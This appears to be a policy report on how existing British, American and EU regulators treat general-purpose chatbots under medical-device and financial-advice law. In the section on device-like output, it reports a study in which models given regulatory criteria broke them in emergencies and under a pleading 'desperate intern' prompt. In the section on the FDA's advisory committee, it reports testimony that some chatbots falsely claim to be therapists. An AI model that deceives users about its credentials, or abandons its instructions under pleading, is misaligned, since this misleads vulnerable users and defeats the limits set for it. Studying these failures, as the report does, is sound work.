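# How existing regulators have handled general-purpose language models

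## General-purpose chatbots and the regulators that were already there

A general-purpose language model is a computer model trained on a very large amount of text that can do many tasks not fixed in advance. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, which replies to what they type or say. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there was no chatbot regulator. The authorities that took an interest had been set up by legislatures for other purposes: approving medical devices, supervising financial firms, protecting personal data, policing misleading sales practices, reviewing mergers and, more recently, dealing with harmful material online.

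General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks because of how they are trained. In the main stage, developers show the model text with the next word (or fragment of a word) hidden, have it guess, and adjust its internal numbers so that the next guess is a little better. They repeat this a huge number of times. Nobody labels the passages by subject, and a model has to learn something about both medicine and pensions to guess well in passages about each. Later stages train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, but they do not limit it to one field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, distinguishes AI systems that perform one specific task from those built on a "foundation model", which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. British officials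 use that term for much the same thing as a general-purpose model.

A person in Britain can ask the same chatbot whether a chest pain needs a hospital, whether to move an old workplace pension, and whether a neighbour has a criminal record. The first question touches the field of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and the second touches that of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The third is a matter for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection authority, because information about a named person's convictions is personal data that the law closely protects. Twenty years ago, the same person would have gone to three different places for help, each with its own rules. Now all three questions can go to one company's product, but a regulator does not have legal power over a reply just because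 the question concerns its field.

### From provider to deployer to user

The provider is the company that develops the model or offers the chatbot under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The user, here the person with the chest pain, may deal with the provider directly or put the same question to a hospital's app. In the second case the hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own service. It pays for access to the provider's model, writes standing instructions for it, and presents the result as its own. A bank might do the same for pension questions, and all three services could run on the same model.

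This matters to a regulator because the provider and the deployer know and control different things. The provider knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, but often knows little about the setting in which a given reply will appear. The deployer knows its patients or customers well, but usually cannot retrain the model or look inside it. Regulators have tended to start with the deployer, which is often a firm they already supervise. According to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, the FCA stresses that financial firms need clear lines of accountability for AI, especially when they buy it from someone else.

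The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability down to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a risk. Bird & Bird describe an ICO audit of AI recruitment tools, which found that several providers had similarly tried to avoid data protection duties by wrongly classing themselves as "processors" and relying on vague contracts. Data protection law puts most duties on a "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, who handles it on instructions. The audit covered specialised hiring tools, but providers of general chatbots could use the same tactic.

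### Sector regulators and economy-wide regulators

The MHRA and the FCA are sector regulators, each responsible for one industry or type of product. A regulator's remit is the set of products, firms and conduct over which it has legal power. For medical devices, the remit depends heavily on intended purpose, meaning what a maker says or shows its product is for. The MHRA's stated view is that AI with a medical purpose very probably counts as a medical device, in which case it must meet the device rules before it goes on the market. A company that sells a symptom checker has plainly declared a medical purpose, but one that sells a general-purpose chatbot has declared no particular purpose, even though people ask the chatbot about chest pain. In finance, the boundary of the remit, which regulators call the perimeter, is defined by a list of activities that generally require authorisation, including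 some kinds of investment advice.

The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) are economy-wide regulators, meaning that they apply the same laws to nearly all industries. The ICO enforces data protection law, and the CMA enforces competition and consumer law. They seldom need to decide what a chatbot is for. If a provider handles information about the neighbour, data protection law applies whether the user was writing a novel or vetting a babysitter.

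These regulators cover the whole economy, but each covers only a narrow subject. In the chest-pain conversation, the ICO could examine what the provider did with the user's health details, but not whether the advice was medically sound. The CMA could pursue a provider that advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a doctor, but could not make it run a clinical trial. An economy-wide regulator's powers are limited even within its own subject. The CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction over four of five AI partnerships it had investigated under merger law since December 2023.

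Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is harder to classify. It resembles an economy-wide regulator because the Online Safety Act 2023, which it enforces, applies to certain kinds of online service regardless of their owners' industry. But like a sector regulator, it has a limited remit. The Act does not cover other kinds of service, and Ofcom has had to publish guidance on which aspects of AI chatbots it covers and which it does not.

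Sector regulators and economy-wide regulators are likely to fall short in different ways. A sector regulator may have the right expertise but no power over the product, while an economy-wide regulator will usually have some power, but only over one aspect of what the product does. Any assessment of whether existing authorities can cope with chatbots therefore needs to consider the two separately. For example, a successful data protection case is poor evidence that a medical regulator could have acted on the same conversation.

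### The tools, and which of them bind

For all these differences, regulators work with much the same tools and tend to use them in a similar order, starting with the mildest.

Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law it already enforces. It is not binding, so a company that ignores it acts unlawfully only if it also breaks the underlying law. A statutory code of practice, such as the one the ICO is developing on AI and automated decisions, carries more weight because courts take such codes into account. Consultations are not binding either. The authority publishes questions or draft rules, and companies can choose whether to respond. The MHRA, for instance, ran a call for evidence on AI in healthcare from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. Authorities also often consult on draft guidance before issuing the final version. Non-binding methods can still change conduct. For example,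 the companies that took part in the ICO's voluntary recruitment audits accepted all of its roughly 300 recommendations.

The first compulsory tool is the information demand, a legally binding order to hand over documents or answer questions. A company can be penalized for refusing, whatever the investigation later finds. This tool is important in chatbot investigations because the provider holds the test results and conversation records, while outsiders can see only the replies. An interim measure is a binding, temporary order to stop or change conduct before the investigation is over. An authority that suspected a chatbot of inventing criminal convictions could order the provider to block such answers while it looked into the cause. Not every authority has this power, and those that do must usually show some urgency.

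Commitments are changes that a company voluntarily promises to make. The regulator makes the promise binding and closes the case without finding that anyone broke the law. This is quicker than a full decision, but it leaves open whether the conduct was illegal, which other companies in the same position might want to know.

A fine is binding, but the company can appeal, which can reduce, delay or undo the fine and any earlier steps the regulator took. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech Ltd for running an AI "nudification" site (a service that makes fake nude images of real people) without the age checks that the Online Safety Act requires. It was only the second time Ofcom had used that power. The ICO fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in 2022, and the case was still in the courts at the end of 2025. The ICO won before the Upper Tribunal that October, and in December Clearview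 got permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

Bird & Bird judged in early 2026 that the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom had issued guidance and avoided enforcement. That seems too strong for Ofcom, given the fine just mentioned and a formal investigation into the use of Grok on the social network X. The same survey records both. The judgment fits the FCA well, since it had taken no enforcement action over AI and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had told firms that it would "not come after you every time something goes wrong".

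### Britain's choice to rely on existing regulators

In most places existing regulators met chatbots by default. Britain made a policy of it. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The department proposed to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop, it argued, should not face the same regulation as a similar one in a medical diagnostic process. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their remits:

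- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome and obtain a remedy

The principles came with no new statutory duties. The department expected to add a duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. It reserved the option not to do so if the voluntary version worked. The duty would have applied to regulators and placed no direct obligation on AI companies. The department rejected a new AI regulator, saying it would cause confusion and probably conflict with existing expert bodies.

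The white paper recognises that general-purpose models are awkward for this scheme. Its foreword says that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. The paper also accepts that some AI risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. One of its hypothetical harms is an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it found on the internet to a user, who tries it and gets hurt. The paper proposes a central government team that would keep a register of AI risks and, where no regulator clearly covered a risk, suggest changes such as widening a regulator's remit. I think the scheme suits deployers best, because a hospital or a bank fixes the context in which a model operates, whereas the user of a general chatbot changes the context with every question.

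The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used, and makes an AI Office in the European Commission responsible for enforcing them. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to override most state AI laws. But according to the law firm Skadden, at least six states had by then passed laws on chatbot risks, and state attorneys general were opening their own investigations.

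In Britain the principles stayed voluntary. The UK government's February guidance, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), left each regulator to decide how to consider them. That month, according to Computer Weekly, the government also said it would consider binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful systems. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the voluntary arrangement, but its AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged regulators to promote AI in their sectors, whereas the white paper had expected them to use their enforcement powers. Labour had also promised an AI bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that consultation on the bill had been delayed and that the bill, expected to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

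Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. By February, Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with remits relating to AI and none dedicated to it. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for both an AI bill and a new regulator. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson acknowledged that the existing framework might not always be sufficient. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain access to a model, no mandatory reporting of incidents and too little power to halt a deployment. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator.

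Ministers have taken small steps, mostly on security. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), raised the possibility in a Commons statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, of using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with AI-driven cyber risks and loss of control over AI systems. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a commentary for UnHerd, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and industry consultation to follow. Even on Smith's reading, the clause belongs to a bill about cyber security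 and essential services, and it seems unlikely to settle who is responsible for a chatbot's pension advice.

The government has kept its wider policy of 2023. Its reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, put four new principles to a committee of senior MPs: human control, transparency from developers, independent verification, and directing AI towards good uses (transcribed in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation, and they have no legal force. He wants G20 countries to reach an agreement by their summit in November 2027 and indicated that common international principles should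 come before a British AI bill, for which the government has set no timetable. Until then, Business Quarter notes, companies that deploy AI in Britain keep their existing duties under data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific law.

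## Deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device

In the United States and the European Union, as in Britain, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, which American law calls its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices, has kept this approach for generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images or other content. The agency wrote in an August 2026 paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a 2026 analysis by the consultancy Innolitics).

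### The American test

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, in the part relevant to chatbots, as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Software can meet this definition. The definition depends on intended use, regardless of accuracy or danger, so a symptom checker is a device even if its results are worthless.

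The hard part is proving what a product is for. Under FDA regulations, this depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency need not take the company's word for it, so a disclaimer helps the company but does not settle the matter. The FDA can consider labels and advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. It can also consider the company's knowledge that people use the product for something the company does not advertise. Since 2021, once the FDA has cleared or approved a device, it will not infer a new intended use solely from the maker's knowledge that health professionals use the device in other ways. The wording of that limit does not cover a general chatbot that the FDA has never cleared.

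In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software function out of the definition. One exclusion covers general wellness: software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot that plans a week of meals or suggests a bedtime routine fits easily. Another covers software that supports clinicians, provided that it meets four conditions:

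- it does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

Software for patients fails the third condition because a patient is not a health care professional. The fourth condition explains this limit. Congress was willing to exempt software if a trained person could check its reasoning and overrule it before making a decision. A patient whose app attributes chest pain to a pulled muscle usually cannot do that. Chatbots may have trouble meeting the fourth condition even when the user is a doctor, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

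The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. It said it would not enforce device rules against clinicians' software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the updated guidance still distinguishes software that supports a professional's judgment from software that replaces it. The agency also loosened some restrictions on wellness products, but Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the treatment of software that counts as a device had not changed. A company offering health advice to consumers still has fewer ways to avoid device regulation than one offering the same advice to doctors.

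### One question put to two products

Suppose a 58-year-old man asks a general chatbot, "My chest has felt tight since this morning and my left arm aches. Do I need to go to hospital?" The chatbot's terms of use state that it is not for diagnosis. He then asks the same question in an app sold as a symptom checker that "tells you how urgent it is". Both reply that these can be signs of a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance now. The two products might run on the same model.

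| Step in the test | General chatbot with a disclaimer | Product sold as a symptom checker |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maker intend it for diagnosis or treatment? | The terms deny it; design and known use may suggest otherwise | Yes, according to its own advertising |
| Does the wellness exclusion apply? | No, the question concerns a possible disease | No, for the same reason |
| Does the clinician-support exclusion apply? | No, the user is a patient | No, for the same reason |
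| Result | Outside the FDA's power unless the agency can prove intent | A device |

The products differ only at the first step. Neither exclusion covers the general chatbot in this conversation, so it stays outside the law only because its provider has not declared a medical purpose. If the provider ran an advertisement in which a customer described how the chatbot had spotted a heart attack, it would give the FDA evidence that it intended a medical use, even if the software had not changed. A company that deploys the model in an app for sorting patients by urgency also gives that app a medical purpose, whatever the model's provider writes in its terms.

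In practice the gap may be narrower than it appears in the table. The FDA has long said that it does not intend to regulate some simple symptom checkers, even if they meet the definition of a device. These include checklists that use common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. But the agency wrote that policy with fixed questionnaires in mind, so the maker of an app that converses freely about chest pain would be unwise to rely on it.

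### Device-like answers and the case for approval

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general models can follow the FDA's criteria for clinician-support software that is not a device. They gave the criteria to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, told them to comply, and asked for help with preventive care and emergencies. The guidance then in force treated support for time-critical decisions as a device function.

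Both models' responses about preventive care stayed within the criteria. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, for example because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding examples of permitted and forbidden output to the instructions did not change the overall rates. The researchers also posed as a "desperate intern" pleading for help. GPT-4 gave the intern device-like advice in 80% of responses with the criteria alone and 68% with examples added. Llama-3 did so in 36% of responses with the criteria alone and 76% with examples.

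Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The legal point remains more relevant. Whether a model is a device under the statute depends on intent, so output of this kind does not make it one, but a company that knows its instructions fail will find it harder to argue that medical use was unintended.

Gilbert and colleagues had gone further in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). They argued that a chatbot that helps patients with diagnosis is a device under both European and American law, and that the models of the time could not win approval because developers had not built them under the quality controls that device law requires, nobody could test their nearly endless range of inputs and outputs, and they produced falsehoods that sounded confident. The argument is good for products sold for medical use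 but weaker for general chatbots, because it has to show from what a chatbot does that its maker intends a medical use.

Meskó and Topol (2023), in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models (or generative AI) in healthcare*, wanted a new regulatory category for language models, separate from the one for earlier medical AI. In *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024), a Harvard Business Review opinion piece, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel argued that the FDA's usual process would not work. The FDA asks makers to prove that a product is safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes, and a language model has no such specific purposes. Ong et al. (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, added that the same input can produce different outputs, which is hard to handle even under the FDA's approach of overseeing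 a device throughout its life. All three publications concern how to review a chatbot once it is a device, and leave open whether a general chatbot is one.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its guidance, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. OpenAI said the service could help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, but that it was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

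Under the American test, the statement about diagnosis helps OpenAI's case, but the design weakens it, because a company that builds a product to read users' medical records would struggle to argue that it didn't expect medical questions. The exclusions help with only parts of the service. Advice on diet or exercise can fall under the wellness exclusion. Another exclusion covers software that stores or displays laboratory results, but not software that interprets them, and people mostly want a chatbot to interpret them. The clinician-support exclusion doesn't apply to a consumer product. Since the FDA judges software function by function, some of ChatGPT Health's functions could be devices while others are not.

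*OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) suggests that professional use of the model could bring OpenAI under FDA scrutiny. Consumer use looks at least as open to regulation under the wording of the statute, because the exclusion for clinical recommendations covers only software for professionals. The FDA would still have to prove that OpenAI intended a medical use, despite the company's express denial. In September 2026, MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview. State lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice rely on other laws.

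### The European and British versions

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain at launch. EU law, like American law, defines a device by its intended purpose, but it ties that purpose more closely to the maker's own words in the label, instructions, promotional material and statements, and clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention what the maker knows about actual use. Under the recitals to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, general-purpose software is not a device merely because people use it in health care. Judged on intent alone, a general chatbot with a careful disclaimer is therefore probably less likely to be classed as a device in the EU than in America.

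The EU is stricter than the US about products that declare a medical purpose. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for clinicians' software, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale.

Britain's rules are based on older EU directives and use much the same test. In March 2023 the MHRA wrote that a language model intended only for general purposes was unlikely to be a device, but that one a developer adapted or promoted for medical purposes probably would be. It has since tested some medical AI products with their makers in a scheme called the AI Airlock. In the case of the man with chest pain, all three jurisdictions would probably find that the symptom checker is a device and that the general chatbot, as its provider describes it, is not.

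### What the FDA had done by mid-2026

The FDA first took generative AI to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 20 and 21 November 2024. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use these devices should be responsible for them. Some questioned whether the agency should be involved at all. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the manufacturers' lobby AdvaMed afterwards thought the FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

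The committee returned to the subject in November 2025, focusing on mental health. According to MedTech Dive, experts were concerned about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health, and told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such claims are hard to assess under a test based on intent. In an advertisement, they would be strong evidence of a medical purpose, but here the model generates them in conversation, perhaps against the provider's instructions.

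By then the FDA was already reviewing an application from UpDoc, a small company whose app helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dosing product called d-Nav. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026. McGuireWoods' legal alert *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company describes its app as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

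The clearance is narrow. According to the FDA's summary, clinicians set each patient's treatment plan, including instructions for adjusting insulin, and the app helps the patient follow it. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose while the language model handles the conversation, and that the FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. In its clearance letter, the FDA also approved a plan for later changes, so UpDoc can make updates that follow it without a new submission.

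Three months after UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices. That seems to conflict with UpDoc's description. Perhaps the FDA looks at the algorithm that sets the dose and does not count an app as generative AI just because it converses. Either way, the case offers little guidance for a chatbot that writes its own medical advice. Levy Friedman said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and focusing on administrative work.

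### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper starts from the problem that nobody can test a device on every input when users can type anything, which Blumenthal and Patel had already described.

The agency's proposed risk framework has two axes. One measures how independently a software function acts, in four steps: giving information that does not direct an action, giving information that does, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the agency's examples, reproduced by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high risk,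 although it is only information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below starting stroke treatment without supervision.

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it on substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. It is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It would look at realistic long conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. It would also count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital does harm.

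The FDA bases its approach to evidence before sale on how medicine trains and assesses doctors. Medical schools examine students' knowledge and skills, supervise their practice, and reassess them later, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. For devices, assessment would begin with benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing away from patients. Makers would test the finished product as users will meet it, not the underlying model alone. The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for people with different accents. The product would also have to stay within its stated scope when a user tries to push it out, although refusing too much would count as a failure too.

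Clinical confirmation would follow. The options, in rising order of rigour, are tests on past patient data, "shadow" use in which the device runs alongside real care without influencing it, encounters with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median practising clinician. That would give developers a realistic standard, though how demanding it is would depend partly on which clinicians are chosen.

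After release, makers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring. Lenz, a specialist writing on a law firm's blog, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, whereas the proposals for review before sale seem to fit existing processes.

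Monitoring matters more when a device's maker does not control the model, because the model's provider can update it and change the behaviour of every medical product built on it. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes, and which of them need the agency's permission rather than just a note in the maker's own records.

It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's provider could give the FDA confidential information about training data, known failures in health care, safeguards and plans for giving notice of updates. With the provider's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing its contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule manufacturer showing the FDA a recipe that it keeps from the drug company using the capsules. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied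 Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. The scheme's weakness is that providers can choose not to take part, and the FDA itself asks what would persuade them to, given their "limited incentive to disclose".

The paper is not binding. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, points out a more basic omission, which is that the FDA does not explain how to tell whether a generative AI function is a device at all. The symptom checker would rank high on the risk grid for answering the chest-pain question, but the general chatbot, giving the same answer,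 would not be on the grid unless the FDA first established that it was a device. Covington also warns that formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, it released an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

### What respondents told the FDA

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, by the 19 October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents model providers as well as device makers and health systems, supports the two axes as a way to think about risk but wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two makers could now place similar products in different parts of the grid. It also warns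 that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories and neglect the actual risk.

The Chamber also opposes treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. An app that collects points to raise at a future appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a medicine today, whether a patient or a clinician uses it. That is true, but it does not answer the FDA's concern about the man with chest pain, who has no clinician to check the reply before it reaches him. On testing, the Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers to measure performance on defined tasks. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a different objection from legal experts, who question the FDA's authority over devices capable of doing a doctor's work.

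Groups representing doctors and hospitals focused on making technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk.

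Some patient advocates want oversight that does not depend on a product's intended purpose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight could cover the general chatbot in the chest-pain example. Congress would probably have to change the definition of a device before the FDA could provide that oversight without proof of medical intent.

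## Deciding whether a chatbot gives regulated financial advice

British financial law depends on what a business does, whereas device law depends mainly on what a maker says its product is for. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption. Breaking the ban is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. The FCA enforces the ban but cannot change the list of regulated activities, which the Treasury sets in secondary legislation.

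### What counts as advice

Advising on investments means advising an investor, or a potential one, on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, such as a share, fund or personal pension. Plain facts about a product are not advice, and neither is the view that shares suit young savers better than cash, because it doesn't identify a particular investment. The adviser must also be in the business of giving such advice, which excludes a friend offering a casual opinion. Mortgage advice and debt counselling are separate regulated activities.

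Since January 2018, advice from most FCA-authorised firms has been regulated only if it is a personal recommendation, meaning one that the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. A broader definition still applies to unauthorised businesses. On the wording of the law, an unauthorised chatbot provider could therefore give regulated advice by saying something that would not count as regulated advice from a bank.

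The Act also restricts financial promotions. A business must not invite or induce people to invest unless it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the message. A chatbot that compares two pension companies evenly is probably not promoting either. If it urged the user to open an account with one, and its provider earned a referral fee, the reply would look much more like a promotion.

### A pension question in five steps

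Suppose a woman of 52 has £40,000 in a former employer's pension scheme and asks a chatbot about it over one evening.

| What she asks | What the chatbot replies | Does a business need authorisation to give this reply? |
|---|---|---|
| How do workplace pensions work? | It explains contributions, tax relief and charges | No, this is information |
| What should people check before combining pensions? | It lists exit fees and guarantees they might lose | No, this is guidance |
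| Do shares suit someone 15 years from retirement? | It replies that they often do | No, this is generic advice about no particular investment |
| Is company A's personal pension better than company B's? | It prefers A's, because the charges are lower | Probably, if the business is unauthorised; most authorised firms need no permission to advise |
| Here are my age, salary and pension statement. Should I move to company A? | It tells her to move | Yes, this is a personal recommendation |

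If the old scheme promises her a set income for life, advising her to give that up is a separate regulated activity. If those benefits are worth more than £30,000, the scheme must check that she has taken advice from an authorised adviser before it lets her transfer. If the chatbot also completed the forms and moved the money, the rules on arranging investments might apply too.

A human adviser would know when the conversation had reached the fifth row, but the woman may not, because she typed in her own details and the chatbot's tone didn't change.

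According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA's position is that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. This distinction depends on a tool's purpose, although the law regulates activities. Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), though he accepts there are "genuine legal complications".

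A provider can argue that its business is selling a general assistant, not advising on investments. An American provider may also be able to use an exclusion for overseas firms whose customers approached them first. But neither argument depends on what the chatbot tells the woman in the fifth row, which would plainly be regulated advice if it came from a financial adviser. The FCA's reading is defensible, but others are possible.

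### The American exclusion for publishers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, including in writing, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications of "general and regular circulation".

The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of several offences, then tried to stop him publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion for publishers. Lowe offered every subscriber the same impersonal commentary, which the Court distinguished from advice fitted to a particular client's needs.

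A chatbot's general remarks about index funds resemble Lowe's newsletters, but a reply based on someone's own pension statement does not. "Regular circulation" also doesn't describe answers produced on request very well. A provider might have a stronger argument that nobody pays it for investment advice, although that is harder to argue if it charges a subscription. British law has a similar exclusion for periodicals and news services, which fits personal replies just as badly.

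The US Advisers Act covers only advice about securities, so advice on which credit card to pay off first falls outside it, whether a person or a chatbot gives it. In Britain, the same advice could involve regulated debt counselling.

### The same answer from a bank

If the woman's bank put the same model in its app, the bank would be responsible for the model's answers to her. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. Under the senior managers regime, named executives are personally accountable for parts of the business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. A bank that makes personal recommendations also needs permission to advise and must check that each recommendation is suitable. If the advice were bad, she could complain to the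 Financial Ombudsman Service.

This is also true when a firm buys the model from someone else, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply. It has also declined to write special rules. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FCA told the Treasury Committee it would rely on existing frameworks, including the Duty and the senior managers regime. If the FCA is right about its remit, neither of these applies to the provider of a general chatbot. Consumer and data protection law still apply, but they do not require anyone to check that a pension transfer suits the woman.

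### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The report, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), came out on 6 July. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, meetings with firms, consumer groups and foreign regulators, and eight focus groups in London and Leeds. Between 21 and 29 April, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts.

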